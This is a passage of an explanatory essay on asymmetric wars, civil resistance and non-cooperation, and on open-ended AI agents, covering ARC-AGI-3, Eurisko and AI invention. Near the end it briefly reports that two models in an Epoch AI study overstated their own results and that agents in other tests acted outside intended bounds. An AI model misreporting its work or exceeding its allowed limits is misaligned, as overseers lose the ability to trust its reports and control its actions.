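North Vietnam's leaders paid attention to American opinion. Official Vietnamese histories list antiwar feeling in the United States among the reasons for the offensive, and Hanoi's strategists had long believed that a democracy would tire of an indecisive war. Vietnamese historians have been reluctant to discuss how the leaders made the decision, so the evidence is incomplete.

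The available evidence suggests that the effect on Washington was mostly luck. The plan depended on an uprising in the South, and the attackers spread out across the country to start one. Hagopian cites a communist general who admitted after the war that the uprising had failed and called the impact in the United States a "fortunate result." A government that mainly wanted to shock American voters could have attacked only the embassy and a few large cities, with far fewer losses.

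Hanoi aimed at a military and political collapse in Saigon but got a change of policy in Washington instead, so Tet is a poor example of a losing side cleverly redefining victory. American officials had helped bring about that change by telling the public to judge the war by whether the enemy could still attack.

### Mack's explanation

Tet was one of several cases in which a much stronger country won most of the battles and then gave up. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, tried to explain them all with what he called asymmetric conflict. He started with the fact that the weaker side could not invade the stronger side's homeland. The war was total for Vietnamese or Algerian insurgents, because they were fighting an occupation of their own country, but limited for the United States or France, because their national survival did not depend on the result.

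A government fighting for survival can put the war ahead of everything else, but in a limited war the military effort has to compete for money and men with welfare programs, tax cuts and other interests. Full mobilization is politically impossible and seems unnecessary, because the stronger side expects to win easily. At the peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam were only about a quarter of one percent of the American population. As the war drags on, casualties, taxes and conscription divide the public or the ruling elite, until the government is no longer politically able to continue.

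An invented example shows how the weaker side can outlast an enemy while suffering more. Suppose an outside power values victory at 30 and loses 5 for each year of war. It should continue only while it expects to win within six years. The insurgents value victory at 400 and lose 20 a year, so they can continue while they expect to win within twenty. They lose four times as much each year and can still wait more than three times as long. The outside power may sensibly enter the war expecting to win in two years, then leave when it realizes that victory is at least seven years away.

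In this theory a battle matters mainly for its effect on politics at home. Mack called Tet a major strategic defeat for the United States because, for the first time, the government refused a military request for more resources even though the situation had worsened. He saw the same pattern in the Battle of Algiers in 1957. French paratroopers destroyed the rebel network in the city, but their use of torture helped create opposition in France, which gave up Algeria within five years. Mack thought the reasoning applied to insurgents of any ideology, whether they used guerrilla warfare, urban terrorism or nonviolence.

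One weakness is that he drew his pattern mostly from wars the insurgents won. He observed that all of those wars had deeply divided the stronger country. To test the theory, a researcher would also need to know how often a stronger country was divided and won anyway.

Mack also assumed that a powerful state cares less about a small war, which is not always true. American leaders came to see South Vietnam as a test of their credibility with every other ally. A government can start a war over something minor and care much more once its reputation is involved.

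### Arreguín-Toft's count of wars

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, tested a different explanation on wars between 1800 and 1998. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's total, since a great power has commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which the halved total was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio after halving was about 50 to 1.

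The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. Arreguín-Toft attributed much of the variation in outcomes to how the two sides fought. A *direct* approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an *indirect* approach aims to break the enemy's will. For the weaker side, an indirect approach means guerrilla warfare. For the stronger side, it means what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, such as attacks on civilians. He argues that nothing offsets the difference in power when both sides use the same approach, but that when they use opposite approaches, the war lasts longer than the stronger side expected, which gives domestic opposition time to grow.

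The results fit his prediction. He doesn't say how many wars are in each group, but the shares he reports for each half-century imply the approximate counts below.

| Approaches | Wars, approximately | Weaker side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 148 | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Opposite | 22 | 63% | 4.9 years |

The 63% is thus based on about 22 wars. The weaker side had much better odds when the approaches were opposite, but the counts imply that it won more wars when they were the same, about 35 compared with about 14.

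Arreguín-Toft also wanted to explain why the weaker side has won more often over time. In his list of cases, it won 19 of the 110 wars that began before 1900, or 17%, so it must have won more than 40% of those since. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches made up about 9% of wars before 1900 and about 19% afterward. At the win rates in the table, that change would raise the weaker side's success rate by only about 4 percentage points, so something else must account for most of the trend.

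Several of his coding decisions also affect the result:

- He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the stronger side, which raises the weaker side's share of victories.
- When the approaches changed during a war, he used the final pair. A side that is losing may change its approach for that reason, so the outcome can influence the category as well as the other way round.
- Bombing that harmed civilians counted as barbarism if it continued after damage assessments had cast doubt on whether it worked. This makes failure part of the definition.
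- His measure of strength leaves out technology. Japan's defeat of China in 1895 counts as a win for the weak, although Japan had the more modern forces.

Vietnam is difficult to classify. Arreguín-Toft divided it into four overlapping contests, two in which both sides used the same approach and two in which they used opposite ones. He judged that the United States lost the two with opposite approaches, then classified the whole war as opposite-approach. He also included the Strategic Hamlets program in the fighting of 1965 to 1973, though it had collapsed before American combat troops arrived. Tet fits his theory as a battle, because the North Vietnamese attacked directly and lost to a stronger army that also fought directly.

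Arreguín-Toft acknowledged that many civil and colonial wars left no record of the forces or strategies used, and that his figures show correlation, not causation. Guerrillas need a refuge and a friendly population, and a side that has both may be more likely to win whatever its strategy. In a later test, *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson studied 286 insurgencies and found that states did worse as their armies became more mechanized. They offered another reason for the trend, arguing that soldiers in vehicles learn less from local people about who the insurgents are.

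### When the stronger side kept going

The stronger side still won about 70% of the wars Arreguín-Toft studied. Mack mentioned Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, where Soviet forces crushed opposition and the Soviet public had no legal way to object. Repressive governments can also suffer political defeat, however. Mack listed Portugal as so far undefeated in its African wars, but in the spring of 1974, after he finished the article, army officers overthrew the Portuguese government, and its successor gave up the colonies.

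In Malaya, the insurgents came mainly from the Chinese minority, so the occupation did not unite the country against the British, who also offered amnesties and political reforms. A stronger side can therefore sometimes weaken the insurgents' commitment before losing its own.

Delay alone doesn't guarantee success either. Russia fought the Muslim tribes of the Caucasus for 29 years, cut down the forests of Chechnya to deprive them of cover, and won in 1859. In South Africa, Boer commanders met in 1900, after the British had captured one of their capitals, and chose guerrilla warfare over surrender, partly because they trusted the British to treat civilians decently. The war became long, bitter and controversial in Britain, as Mack's theory predicts. But the British put Boer families in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers surrendered in 1902.

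## Civil resistance and refusing to cooperate

Guerrillas like the Boers inflict losses on a stronger enemy for as long as it continues a war. People without weapons can try to do the same through *non-cooperation*, which means withholding the work, obedience or recognition that an opponent depends on, as in strikes, boycotts and tax refusal. Civil resistance is an organized campaign that combines such methods with marches and other unarmed protest.

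### From La Boétie to Gene Sharp

The French writer Étienne de La Boétie made the basic argument around 1550 in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he can watch and punish millions of people only with the eyes and hands they lend him. If they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone attacking him. La Boétie thought they kept serving partly out of habit and partly for profit. Five or six men gain directly from the tyrant's favor, six hundred gain from those men, and six thousand gain from the six hundred.

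The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this into a theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). He argued that a ruler's power comes from authority, from people's labor, skills and willingness to obey, from material resources, and from the ability to punish. All of these depend on cooperation, including punishment, which requires people to make arrests and guard prisons. Sharp listed 198 methods of nonviolent action, from petitions to strikes and sit-ins. He thought they could win by changing the opponent's mind, by making concessions preferable to continued conflict, or by leaving the opponent unable to carry out any policy.

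His case was practical rather than moral. Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) note in *Why Civil Resistance Works* that most people in nonviolent struggles have not been committed to nonviolence on principle.

The theory is more convincing about a whole population than about any one person. If only one clerk refuses an order, he loses his job and the ruler replaces him. Refusal threatens the ruler only when many people expect each other to join in.

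### How a ruler's supporters defect

Organizers call the institutions that a ruler relies on "pillars of support." These include the army, the police, the civil service, business, unions, churches and the media. In Krugman's 2025 interview *Talking With Erica Chenoweth*, Chenoweth explains that people in these institutions only need to stop cooperating with the ruler, not change sides.

People stop cooperating with a government for different reasons. When crowds converged on Belgrade in 2000 to demand that President Slobodan Milošević leave office, police officers ignored an order to fire. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) reports that some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin in the crowd. In South Africa, many white business owners publicly supported the anti-apartheid movement after strikes, boycotts and sanctions had pressured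 them.

A model that the sociologist Mark Granovetter published in 1978 shows how small differences between two police forces can produce opposite results. In a force of ten, each officer will refuse to shoot once enough colleagues have refused. The first needs nobody else to refuse, the second needs one other, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth. The first officer refuses, then the second, and soon all ten have refused. If the second officer needs two others instead of one, the first still refuses, but nobody follows. An outsider could hardly tell the two forces apart beforehand, which helps explain why a government can look secure until shortly before it falls. Because one officer can make this much difference, a ruler may also gain a lot by purging a few doubtful officers.

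A very fast case of civil resistance occurred in South Korea in December 2024, after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening. Chenoweth credits the unions, which called people to parliament and threatened a general strike, with persuading the generals and others around Yoon that the plan would not work. Within about three hours, parliament had also voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, so the strike threat was probably not decisive by itself.

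### The Kapp Putsch, 1920

The Treaty of Versailles obliged Germany to shrink its army and disband the Freikorps, volunteer units that had formed after the First World War. The government ordered one of them, a naval brigade, to disband, but General Walther von Lüttwitz refused to give it up. About 5,000 of its men marched into Berlin early on March 13, 1920. Most of the army's leaders would not fire on fellow soldiers, so President Friedrich Ebert and most of his ministers fled. Wolfgang Kapp, an official from East Prussia, declared himself chancellor.

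The Social Democrats in the government had left behind a call for a general strike, and the unions took it up. March 13 was a Saturday, so the strike reached its full extent only on Monday. As many as 12 million people eventually took part. In Berlin the trains and trams stopped, and much of the city lost gas, electricity and water.

Kapp was in trouble even before Monday, because most senior civil servants would not take his orders. The central bank also refused to release money without an authorized signature, and he needed it to pay his troops. His soldiers controlled the streets of the capital throughout the coup, but they could not run a ministry or a power station. On March 17, with the Berlin security police also turning against him, Kapp gave up and left.

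It helped the strikers that Kapp had little support outside Berlin and the east, and that many army commanders were waiting to see who would win. The strike was less effective against the government it had saved. The unions stayed out for several more days to demand reforms, but they did not get most of them. In the Ruhr, the coal and steel region in the west, workers who had taken up arms against the coup fought on. The government sent in troops, including Freikorps, who killed more than 1,000 people.

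### The Ruhr, 1923

On January 11, 1923, French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on the timber and coal it owed as reparations for the war. Germany was too weak to fight, so Chancellor Wilhelm Cuno's government called for passive resistance. It stopped reparations to the two countries and told officials and railway workers in the region not to take orders from the occupiers, and miners were to dig no coal for France.

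At first France got much less coal than Germany had been delivering before the invasion. The occupiers then began replacing the people who refused, bringing in their own staff to run the railways. They seized coal already lying at the mines, expelled well over 100,000 people, including the families of officials and railwaymen, and cut the region off from trade with the rest of Germany. On March 31, French soldiers fired on workers at the Krupp factory in Essen and killed 13. Some Germans turned to blowing up railway lines, which brought harsher punishments.

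The German government paid the wages of people who were not working and supported their employers, while it lost the region's taxes and bought coal abroad. It covered the cost by printing money. Inflation had been severe before the occupation, but now the currency collapsed. A dollar cost about 18,000 marks on average in January and more than 100 million by late September. Gustav Stresemann, who had become chancellor in August, called off the resistance on September 26, and the mine owners soon agreed to deliver coal to France.

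France did not get all it wanted either. Its own currency weakened, Britain and the United States pushed for a settlement, and a plan agreed in 1924 reduced Germany's annual payments. The last troops left the Ruhr in 1925. The resistance had made the occupation more expensive, but Germany had run out of money first. Kapp needed working ministries within days, and the strikers had to go without pay only briefly, while the French could manage for months with imported railwaymen.

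### Stephan and Chenoweth's count

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth studied how often such campaigns succeed, using 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. They gathered the nonviolent cases from the scholarly literature and asked experts which ones were missing. Most of the violent cases came from a database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

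By this measure, 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth argued that this was mainly because more people will join a campaign that does not ask them to kill, and because a government that attacks unarmed people is more likely to turn the public and its own supporters against it. Among campaigns that a government met with violence, the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed fully.

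Large-scale defections by the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success, but nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether such defections occurred. Stephan and Chenoweth suggested that officials may change their loyalties even when soldiers do not, as in several of the Eastern European revolutions of 1989.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) extended the count to 2019. Of the 565 campaigns that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent ones and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded. This time, a campaign counted as a success only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. By that standard, India's independence movement, which inspired many other campaigns, was only a partial success.

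### Disputes over the data

Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledged that their data might overrepresent successes, because a nonviolent movement that the police crush in its first weeks may never be recorded. In their data, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones. Missing failures could explain the whole gap only if the researchers had overlooked about 104 of them for every 100 nonviolent campaigns they listed. The data also leave out armed uprisings that ended before 1,000 people had died in battle, whether they won or lost, so the 26% could be too low or too high.

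People may also choose nonviolence where they expect it to work. Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns still do much better after accounting for the type of government, its military capacity and its use of repression. Peace Science Digest, summarizing Chenoweth's research, reports that 80% of nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 met with lethal violence. Between 1955 and 2013, however, mass killings occurred in 23% of nonviolent campaigns, compared with 68% of violent ones. Nonviolence may have restrained governments, or it may have been more common under governments less inclined to massacre people.

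Another criticism is that dividing campaigns into violent and nonviolent is too crude. Three Acres and Cow's *Who benefits from strong but false claims about the empirical success* (2025), a blog post, objects that the data leave out riots, vandalism and sabotage, although people cite the data to show that riots hurt a movement. By Chenoweth's count, about 40% of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe. A later version of the data, which Chenoweth and Shay (2022) describe in *Updating nonviolent campaigns*, records how widespread and intense that violence was.

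Chenoweth argues that fringe violence usually harms a movement, because it brings indiscriminate repression and makes the victims look less innocent. Governments sometimes send in agents to provoke such violence. But movements, like governments that are losing wars, may turn to violence because they are already failing.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) went further in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, which reanalyzed Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. They found that the book misreported some results in ways that favored civil resistance, and that other results did not hold after modest, reasonable changes to the statistical models. They concluded that comparisons between countries give no clear basis for saying nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they also found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan responded that August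 with a working paper, listed on Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page, in whose title they call the evidence "Surprisingly Strong."

The 53% and 26% success rates are still a reasonable summary of the campaigns on the list. But Crabtree and Holbein cast doubt on whether the choice of method caused the difference, so an organizer can't assume that an armed movement would double its chances by switching to nonviolent methods.

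### The 3.5% figure

In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth said that no campaign in the data had failed after 3.5% of the population took part at its peak. Activists have since treated that number as a target, which in the United States would mean nearly 12 million people. Convergence, an American magazine for organizers, estimated that nearly 2% of the population joined the first "No Kings" protests against President Trump in June 2025.

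Chenoweth now calls the figure a rule of thumb and names two exceptions. In Bahrain, about 7% of the population joined the protests that began in 2011, and the monarchy survived. In Brunei, an armed rebellion in the 1960s involved some 4,000 people, about 4% of the population, and failed. The original study covered the years of Brunei's rebellion, so the rule had an exception from the start.

A perfect record is also weaker evidence when few campaigns have reached the 3.5% mark. If 15 had reached it and all had won, the true risk of failure could still be as high as 18%. Chenoweth told Krugman that none of the early campaigns was aiming for 3.5%. They reached it after long work building organizations and winning over supporters, many of whom never marched. A movement that uses social media to get the same number into the streets for one day may have done none of this work.

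### Why success rates have fallen

Nonviolent campaigns have become much more common and less successful. Chenoweth's 2020 article gives these figures.

| Nonviolent campaigns | 1980s | 1990s | 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | above 40% | 65% | below 34% |
| Average share of population at peak | 2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Had a violent fringe | 30–35% | 30–35% | more than half |

In 2020 Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. They were smaller, more often had violent fringes, and relied on demonstrations, which are easy to organize online, while neglecting strikes, which do more damage to a government. Online organizing also made it easier for the police to identify people.

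By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to what governments had learned. Harvard Magazine reports that rulers now train soldiers and police not to sympathize with crowds, purge officers of doubtful loyalty, and borrow forces or advisers from one another. Defections by security forces have become rarer. Only 8% of armed campaigns have succeeded since 2010, which supports this explanation because too many marches and too few strikes can't account for the failure of armed campaigns.

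Harvard's Ash Center states on its *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated in about 90% of cases since 2010. This seems to conflict with a success rate of about a third, probably because the two figures measure different things. A campaign can remove a ruler, and so succeed by Chenoweth's definition, without achieving democracy. Egypt's protesters, for example, brought down Hosni Mubarak in 2011, but the army took power two years later.

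In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?* (October 2026), Race Maksimovic and Raqib argue that the theory of nonviolent action is sound, but that movements have reduced it to street protest while governments have modernized repression. They also think that judging a movement by whether one round of protest brings down one leader hides real gains. They cite a 2026 report by the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, as finding that nearly three quarters of humanity now lives under autocratic rule. Both work for organizations that promote nonviolent action, so they have a stake in the theory, but the need they stress to rebuild non-cooperation also follows from Chenoweth's figures.

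### What the opponent has to need

Refusal works only if the opponent needs something the resisters can withhold, and can't get it elsewhere before the resisters run out of money or courage.

Suppose an occupier earns 100 a month from a province's mines and spends 40 a month holding the province. If a strike stops 70% of production, the occupier earns 30 but still spends 40, so it loses 10 a month. If it then spends another 10 a month on outside workers who make up half of the lost production, it earns 65, spends 50, and can stay. An occupier that wants the land without the people would lose almost nothing from a strike, as would any other opponent, human or machine, that needed little human labor.

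Bahrain's rulers could replace the cooperation that protesters were able to withhold. The kingdom's security forces recruited heavily abroad and largely excluded the Shia majority, from which most of the protesters came. In March 2011, Saudi Arabia also sent troops. Chenoweth believes they were sent to avoid defections, though Bahrain's own forces did most of the repression.

When an opponent does not depend on the resisters, they can sometimes put pressure on it through people it does depend on. Gandhi counted on newspapers to show the British public how colonial forces treated peaceful Indians, because a British government could not ignore British voters. This approach works only if the audience hears about the repression, objects to it, and has some influence over the government.

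The Albanians of Kosovo had much less to withhold. Around 1990, Milošević's government in Serbia took away the province's autonomy and dismissed most Albanians from public jobs. Led by Ibrahim Rugova, the Albanians, who made up the great majority of the population, boycotted elections, collected their own taxes, and taught their children in private houses for most of the decade. But the government wanted the territory and had already shown it was willing to do without their work. When the 1995 agreement that ended the war in Bosnia did nothing for Kosovo, more Albanians began to support an armed group. Serbian control ended only after NATO's bombing campaign in 1999.

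Milošević lost power the next year, when Serbs refused to cooperate with him. After he tried to deny his defeat in the September 2000 election, workers went on strike at the Kolubara mines, which supplied the coal for about half of Serbia's electricity. He sent police to the mines, but they did little to stop the thousands of people who came to support the strikers, and he resigned within days.

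## AI agents that learn unstated rules and invent moves

The strikers at Kolubara could try anything they thought of, whereas Libratus was limited to the legal moves of poker. An *open-ended agent* is an AI system with no fixed list of moves. It sets its own intermediate goals and acts through general tools, such as a web browser or a programming language. Most such agents are language models running inside a *harness*, the software that gives a model memory, tools and a way to act.

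Programmers give a poker program its rules and goal, but an agent in unfamiliar surroundings has to discover them by trying things and watching what happens. It builds a model of how its surroundings work, decides what to aim for, and plans how to reach it. If it lacks a tool it needs, it can write one. An agent that did all this well would weaken the fifth step of the objection, which says that skill at choosing among listed moves does not carry over to a contest that changes.

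### Games with no stated rules

The best-known test of these skills is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and the later levels combine what the player has learned.

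The designers tried to keep out anything a player might recognize, including words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go." They also compared the games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps the rest, which are harder, private so that developers can't train their models on them.

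ARC Prize tested the games on 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter with it. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize's slogan that humans score 100% therefore means that at least two people solved each game, not that most people can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

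Scores depend on how many actions a player takes. For each level, ARC Prize divides the number of actions the median successful tester needed by the number the AI used, then squares the result. If the tester needed 10 actions, an AI that needed 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that needed 100 gets 1%. Thinking and running code don't count as actions. Later levels carry more weight, so in a game with five levels, an agent that matches people on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

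Squaring penalizes agents that try everything, but it also gives fairly capable agents low scores. An agent that finished every level of every game using three times as many actions as people would score only 11%.

### From below 1% to 100%

The four leading models reported in March 2026 scored very poorly, from 0.10% (Grok 4.20) to 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6). ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, examines 160 records of play to explain why two newer models did no better. The models often identified what a key did but not how to use it to win. They also mistook the games for familiar ones, as when GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout.

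Some models won a level with a mistaken idea of the rules. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions, though it wrongly treated a click as a way to teleport its character. That error didn't matter on the first level, but the second required matching shapes and pushing them, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

Scores then rose quickly. In the table, the standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes, while the provider's harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December figures, which the foundation released on December 4.

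| Model and month, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.50% | no figure |
| GPT-5.5, May | 0.43% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | no figure |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | no figure |

The gap between the columns comes mostly from differences in what the model can remember. OpenAI found in July that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an interest in finding fault with a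 test its model had failed, but the September results support its explanation. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the provider's harness at every reasoning setting. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

ARC Prize argues that the standard harness treats every company's model alike, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down. The harness is reasonable for comparing models, but the higher figures are more useful for judging what an agent could do in a conflict, since anyone seriously using an agent would give it the best memory available.

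### How agents work out a game

Many of the successful agents build an explicit model of the game. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness in which the language model first decides which patches of color are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts what each action will do, and checks the program against everything it has seen. It plans its moves by running this program, and revises the program when the game doesn't match the prediction. With two Claude models, the harness scored 99% on the public games.

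*Twin* (2026) tested a similar method. One model scored 7.8% when it played directly, 61.1% in an ordinary coding harness, and 93.3% when it also built a model of the game. The comparison may overstate the method's benefit, because 7.8% is also GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the private games, and outside researchers normally have access only to the easier public ones. *Twin* found that working out the rules was manageable but working out the goal was harder, because an agent can't plan, even with a perfect model of the game, until it knows what it is trying to achieve.

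Some of the early failures had little to do with discovering rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games in five games that used short strings of text instead of colored grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the original test in March, cleared every level of all five. The imitations were inexact, and the study could not reproduce people's advantage in efficiency on them, but the result suggests that the model could already discover such rules when it didn't have to reason about pictures.

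Astra's play in September showed how much agents had improved. It wrote its notes in a compact algebra it had invented. For example, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded two steps of a plan for moving colored mechanisms. In a separate trial, with a harness that let it run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened.

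With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. People are still cheaper, at about $13 for each game attempted, while the best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game.

Much smaller systems can do some of this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran a compressed open model on a single graphics processor, without internet access. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses, and reusable scripts. The entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard.

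### Hidden rules are still fixed rules

ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic, have closed-ended mechanics and goals, and do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The games are also small. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that reduced the 25 public games to 283 rules, with a median of 10 per game. The player knows the available keys and clicks from the start, and only their effects are hidden. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has a closed set of hidden rules rather than an open action space.

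Rules are easier to learn in a deterministic game. If pressing a key in a certain position turns a block once, it always will, so one careful experiment can settle the question for the rest of the game. A player may still settle on an explanation too soon. *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026) points out that a player can finish a level while several explanations of it are still possible, as Opus did with a theory that involved teleporting. This happens by accident in ARC-AGI-3, but a human opponent could arrange it deliberately by letting a false theory succeed until acting on it does the player serious harm.

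*VISTA* (2026) notes that the levels of a game share their basic mechanics but introduce new objects and constraints, so an agent has to keep extending what it knows. The designers wrote these additions in advance and checked that people could handle them, whereas an enemy would choose additions that the player could not handle.

### Eurisko and the Traveller tournaments

An AI program surprised human opponents with its inventions long before language models existed. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered a program called Eurisko in a tournament of Trillion Credit Squadron, part of the science fiction game Traveller. Players followed several hundred rules to spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, then fought each other's fleets. Eurisko used heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could modify them as well as its fleet designs. It simulated battles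 to find out which designs did well.

Most players expected large warships to win. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981*, a Traveller forum post by collins355, lists 96 ships in Eurisko's fleet, 75 of them missile ships built inside armored asteroids. Each missile ship weighed 11,100 tons, while a conventional dreadnought might weigh 75,000. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO’s Winning Fleet* reproduces a passage in which the writer Eric Drexler recounts that the other contestants laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. Eurisko won all six rounds, although nobody connected with it had played the game before.

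The organizers changed the rules for 1982 to try to stop Eurisko, but Lenat returned with the program and a very different fleet and won again. Spinward Flow, a member of a Traveller forum, understood the new fleet to consist of fast, unarmored ships in place of slow, armored ones. According to *Hobby Pages* (2025), a Traveller player's blog, the organizers then asked Lenat not to take part in 1983.

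Every ship in the winning fleets was legal, but the rules allowed far more fleets than anyone could list, so a legal design could still be one that no rival had considered. Lenat later told the New Yorker that the other players had filled gaps in the rules with whatever seemed realistic, while Eurisko had too little information about the world to do that. One of its tactics was to sink its own ships as soon as they were damaged.

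The victory was a smaller feat of machine invention than it sounds. Lenat guided the program's search, and he credited the first win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. Its opponents were also inexperienced, because 1981 was the first year of these tournaments. Housman (1982) observed in *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications*, a draft of proposed changes, that "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles had won that year's tournaments, contrary to many expectations. *Hobby Pages* adds that the human runner-up in Eurisko's tournament had a similar fleet, which would also have beaten the conventional ones. At least one person had therefore found much the same idea without a program.

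### Invention in mathematics and AI research

The best recent evidence that AI systems can invent comes from mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. A proof-checking program confirmed a formal version of the proof. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

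Most AI results on well-known open problems in mathematics were not counterexamples, so AI systems don't seem to succeed mainly by searching huge numbers of cases for an exception to a conjecture. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, examined the 300 open problems that mathematicians mention most. It found that counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in six months. These counts don't measure originality directly, since a proof can settle a famous problem by combining known methods. Moshkovitz's judgment addresses originality more directly, but it concerns only one proof.

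First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, provides a more controlled comparison. In October it gave five systems ten problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. This shows that the systems can find arguments for themselves, but not that the arguments were new to mathematics, since human solutions already existed.

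Results in AI research have been weaker. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the human method, so their results are weak evidence that they can invent one. The study covered only one method, and Sol is older than Astra.

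The difference between the two fields may come from how mistakes are found in each. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof with certainty, and a system can use it as often as needed. An experiment in AI research takes time and money, and its result may be partly luck. If that is the explanation, inventing new moves in a war should be harder still, because trials are rare and the enemy tries to conceal whether they worked. It would be especially dangerous there to rely on an agent that overrates its own ideas, as Epoch AI's two models did.

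An agent that pursues a solution hard enough can also exceed the limits its makers intended. ARC Prize saw no sign that Astra tried to break out of its enclosed environment, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that agents acted outside the intended bounds of other tests.

### Rules that change during play

Learning hidden rules, inventing within known rules, and coping with an opponent who changes the rules during play are different abilities. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well agents learn hidden rules that stay fixed, and the best agents now do this more efficiently than a typical person who succeeds at the test. Mathematics, AI research and the Traveller tournaments test invention within known rules, and agents' performance there ranges from brilliant to poor. None of these tests has an opponent who changes the rules partway through. The Traveller organizers came closest, but they changed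 the rules between tournaments, so Lenat and Eurisko could study them before designing a fleet.

Learning quickly should help against such an opponent, as long as the agent notices the change. Suppose a contest lasts 200 actions. An agent earns nothing while it learns the rules, then one point per action. Each time the opponent changes the rules, the agent has to learn them again. The table shows total points for two agents that notice every change immediately.

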